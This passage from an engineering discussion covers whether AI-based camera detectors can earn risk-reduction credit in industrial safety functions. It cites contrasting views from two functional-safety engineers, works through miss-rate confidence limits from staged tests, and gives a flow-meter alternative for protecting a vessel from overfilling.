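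Some engineers would go further in keeping AI out of safety functions. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a mailing-list post about self-driving cars, Chambers (2025) argues that the most effective way to reach the highest integrity levels is to remove the AI "black box". Chambers has worked on safety-critical systems for 50 years, beginning with software that controlled potentially explosive chemical reactions. Few extruder trips would need the highest level, but the argument that nobody fully understands how these networks work also applies to vision sensors.

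Kindermann (2025) raises the opposite concern in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a post in the same discussion. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify that risk after an accident, but thinks engineers may one day have to justify not using AI that would have prevented one. Kindermann still wants requirements and versions to be managed properly, and solid proof that the concept works, even when the AI reduces risk by less than SIL 1 requires.

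The case for giving a detector some safety credit is strongest where no conventional instrument works, as with flare smoke or the melt level during startup. Without that credit, the hazard remains, and guarding against it may be left to an operator who watches the same camera along with many other screens.

Any credit for risk reduction should be based on the upper confidence limit of the detector's miss rate. If the detector catches all 20 staged splashes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, so it would reduce risk about sevenfold. If it catches nine of ten staged camera slips, the miss rate could be as high as 39%, and the reduction would be only about 2.5-fold. Since no one knows which disturbance will come next, 2.5 is the more defensible figure, and it applies only to the kinds of disturbance tested.

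Before relying on this credit, engineers should look for another way to control the same hazard. For example, if each startup begins with an empty vessel, a flow meter can protect the vessel without a camera or a level instrument. The meter adds up the polymer fed in and stops the feed when the total reaches 70% of the vessel's capacity. The feed then stays off until someone confirms the level, which cannot be much above 70% even if the screw has removed nothing.

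There is no equally simple substitute for a camera in judging smoke from a flare. But missing a smoky image usually leads mainly to extra pollution, not an explosion, so a small credit for the detector is easier to justify on a flare than on a vessel that can overfill.
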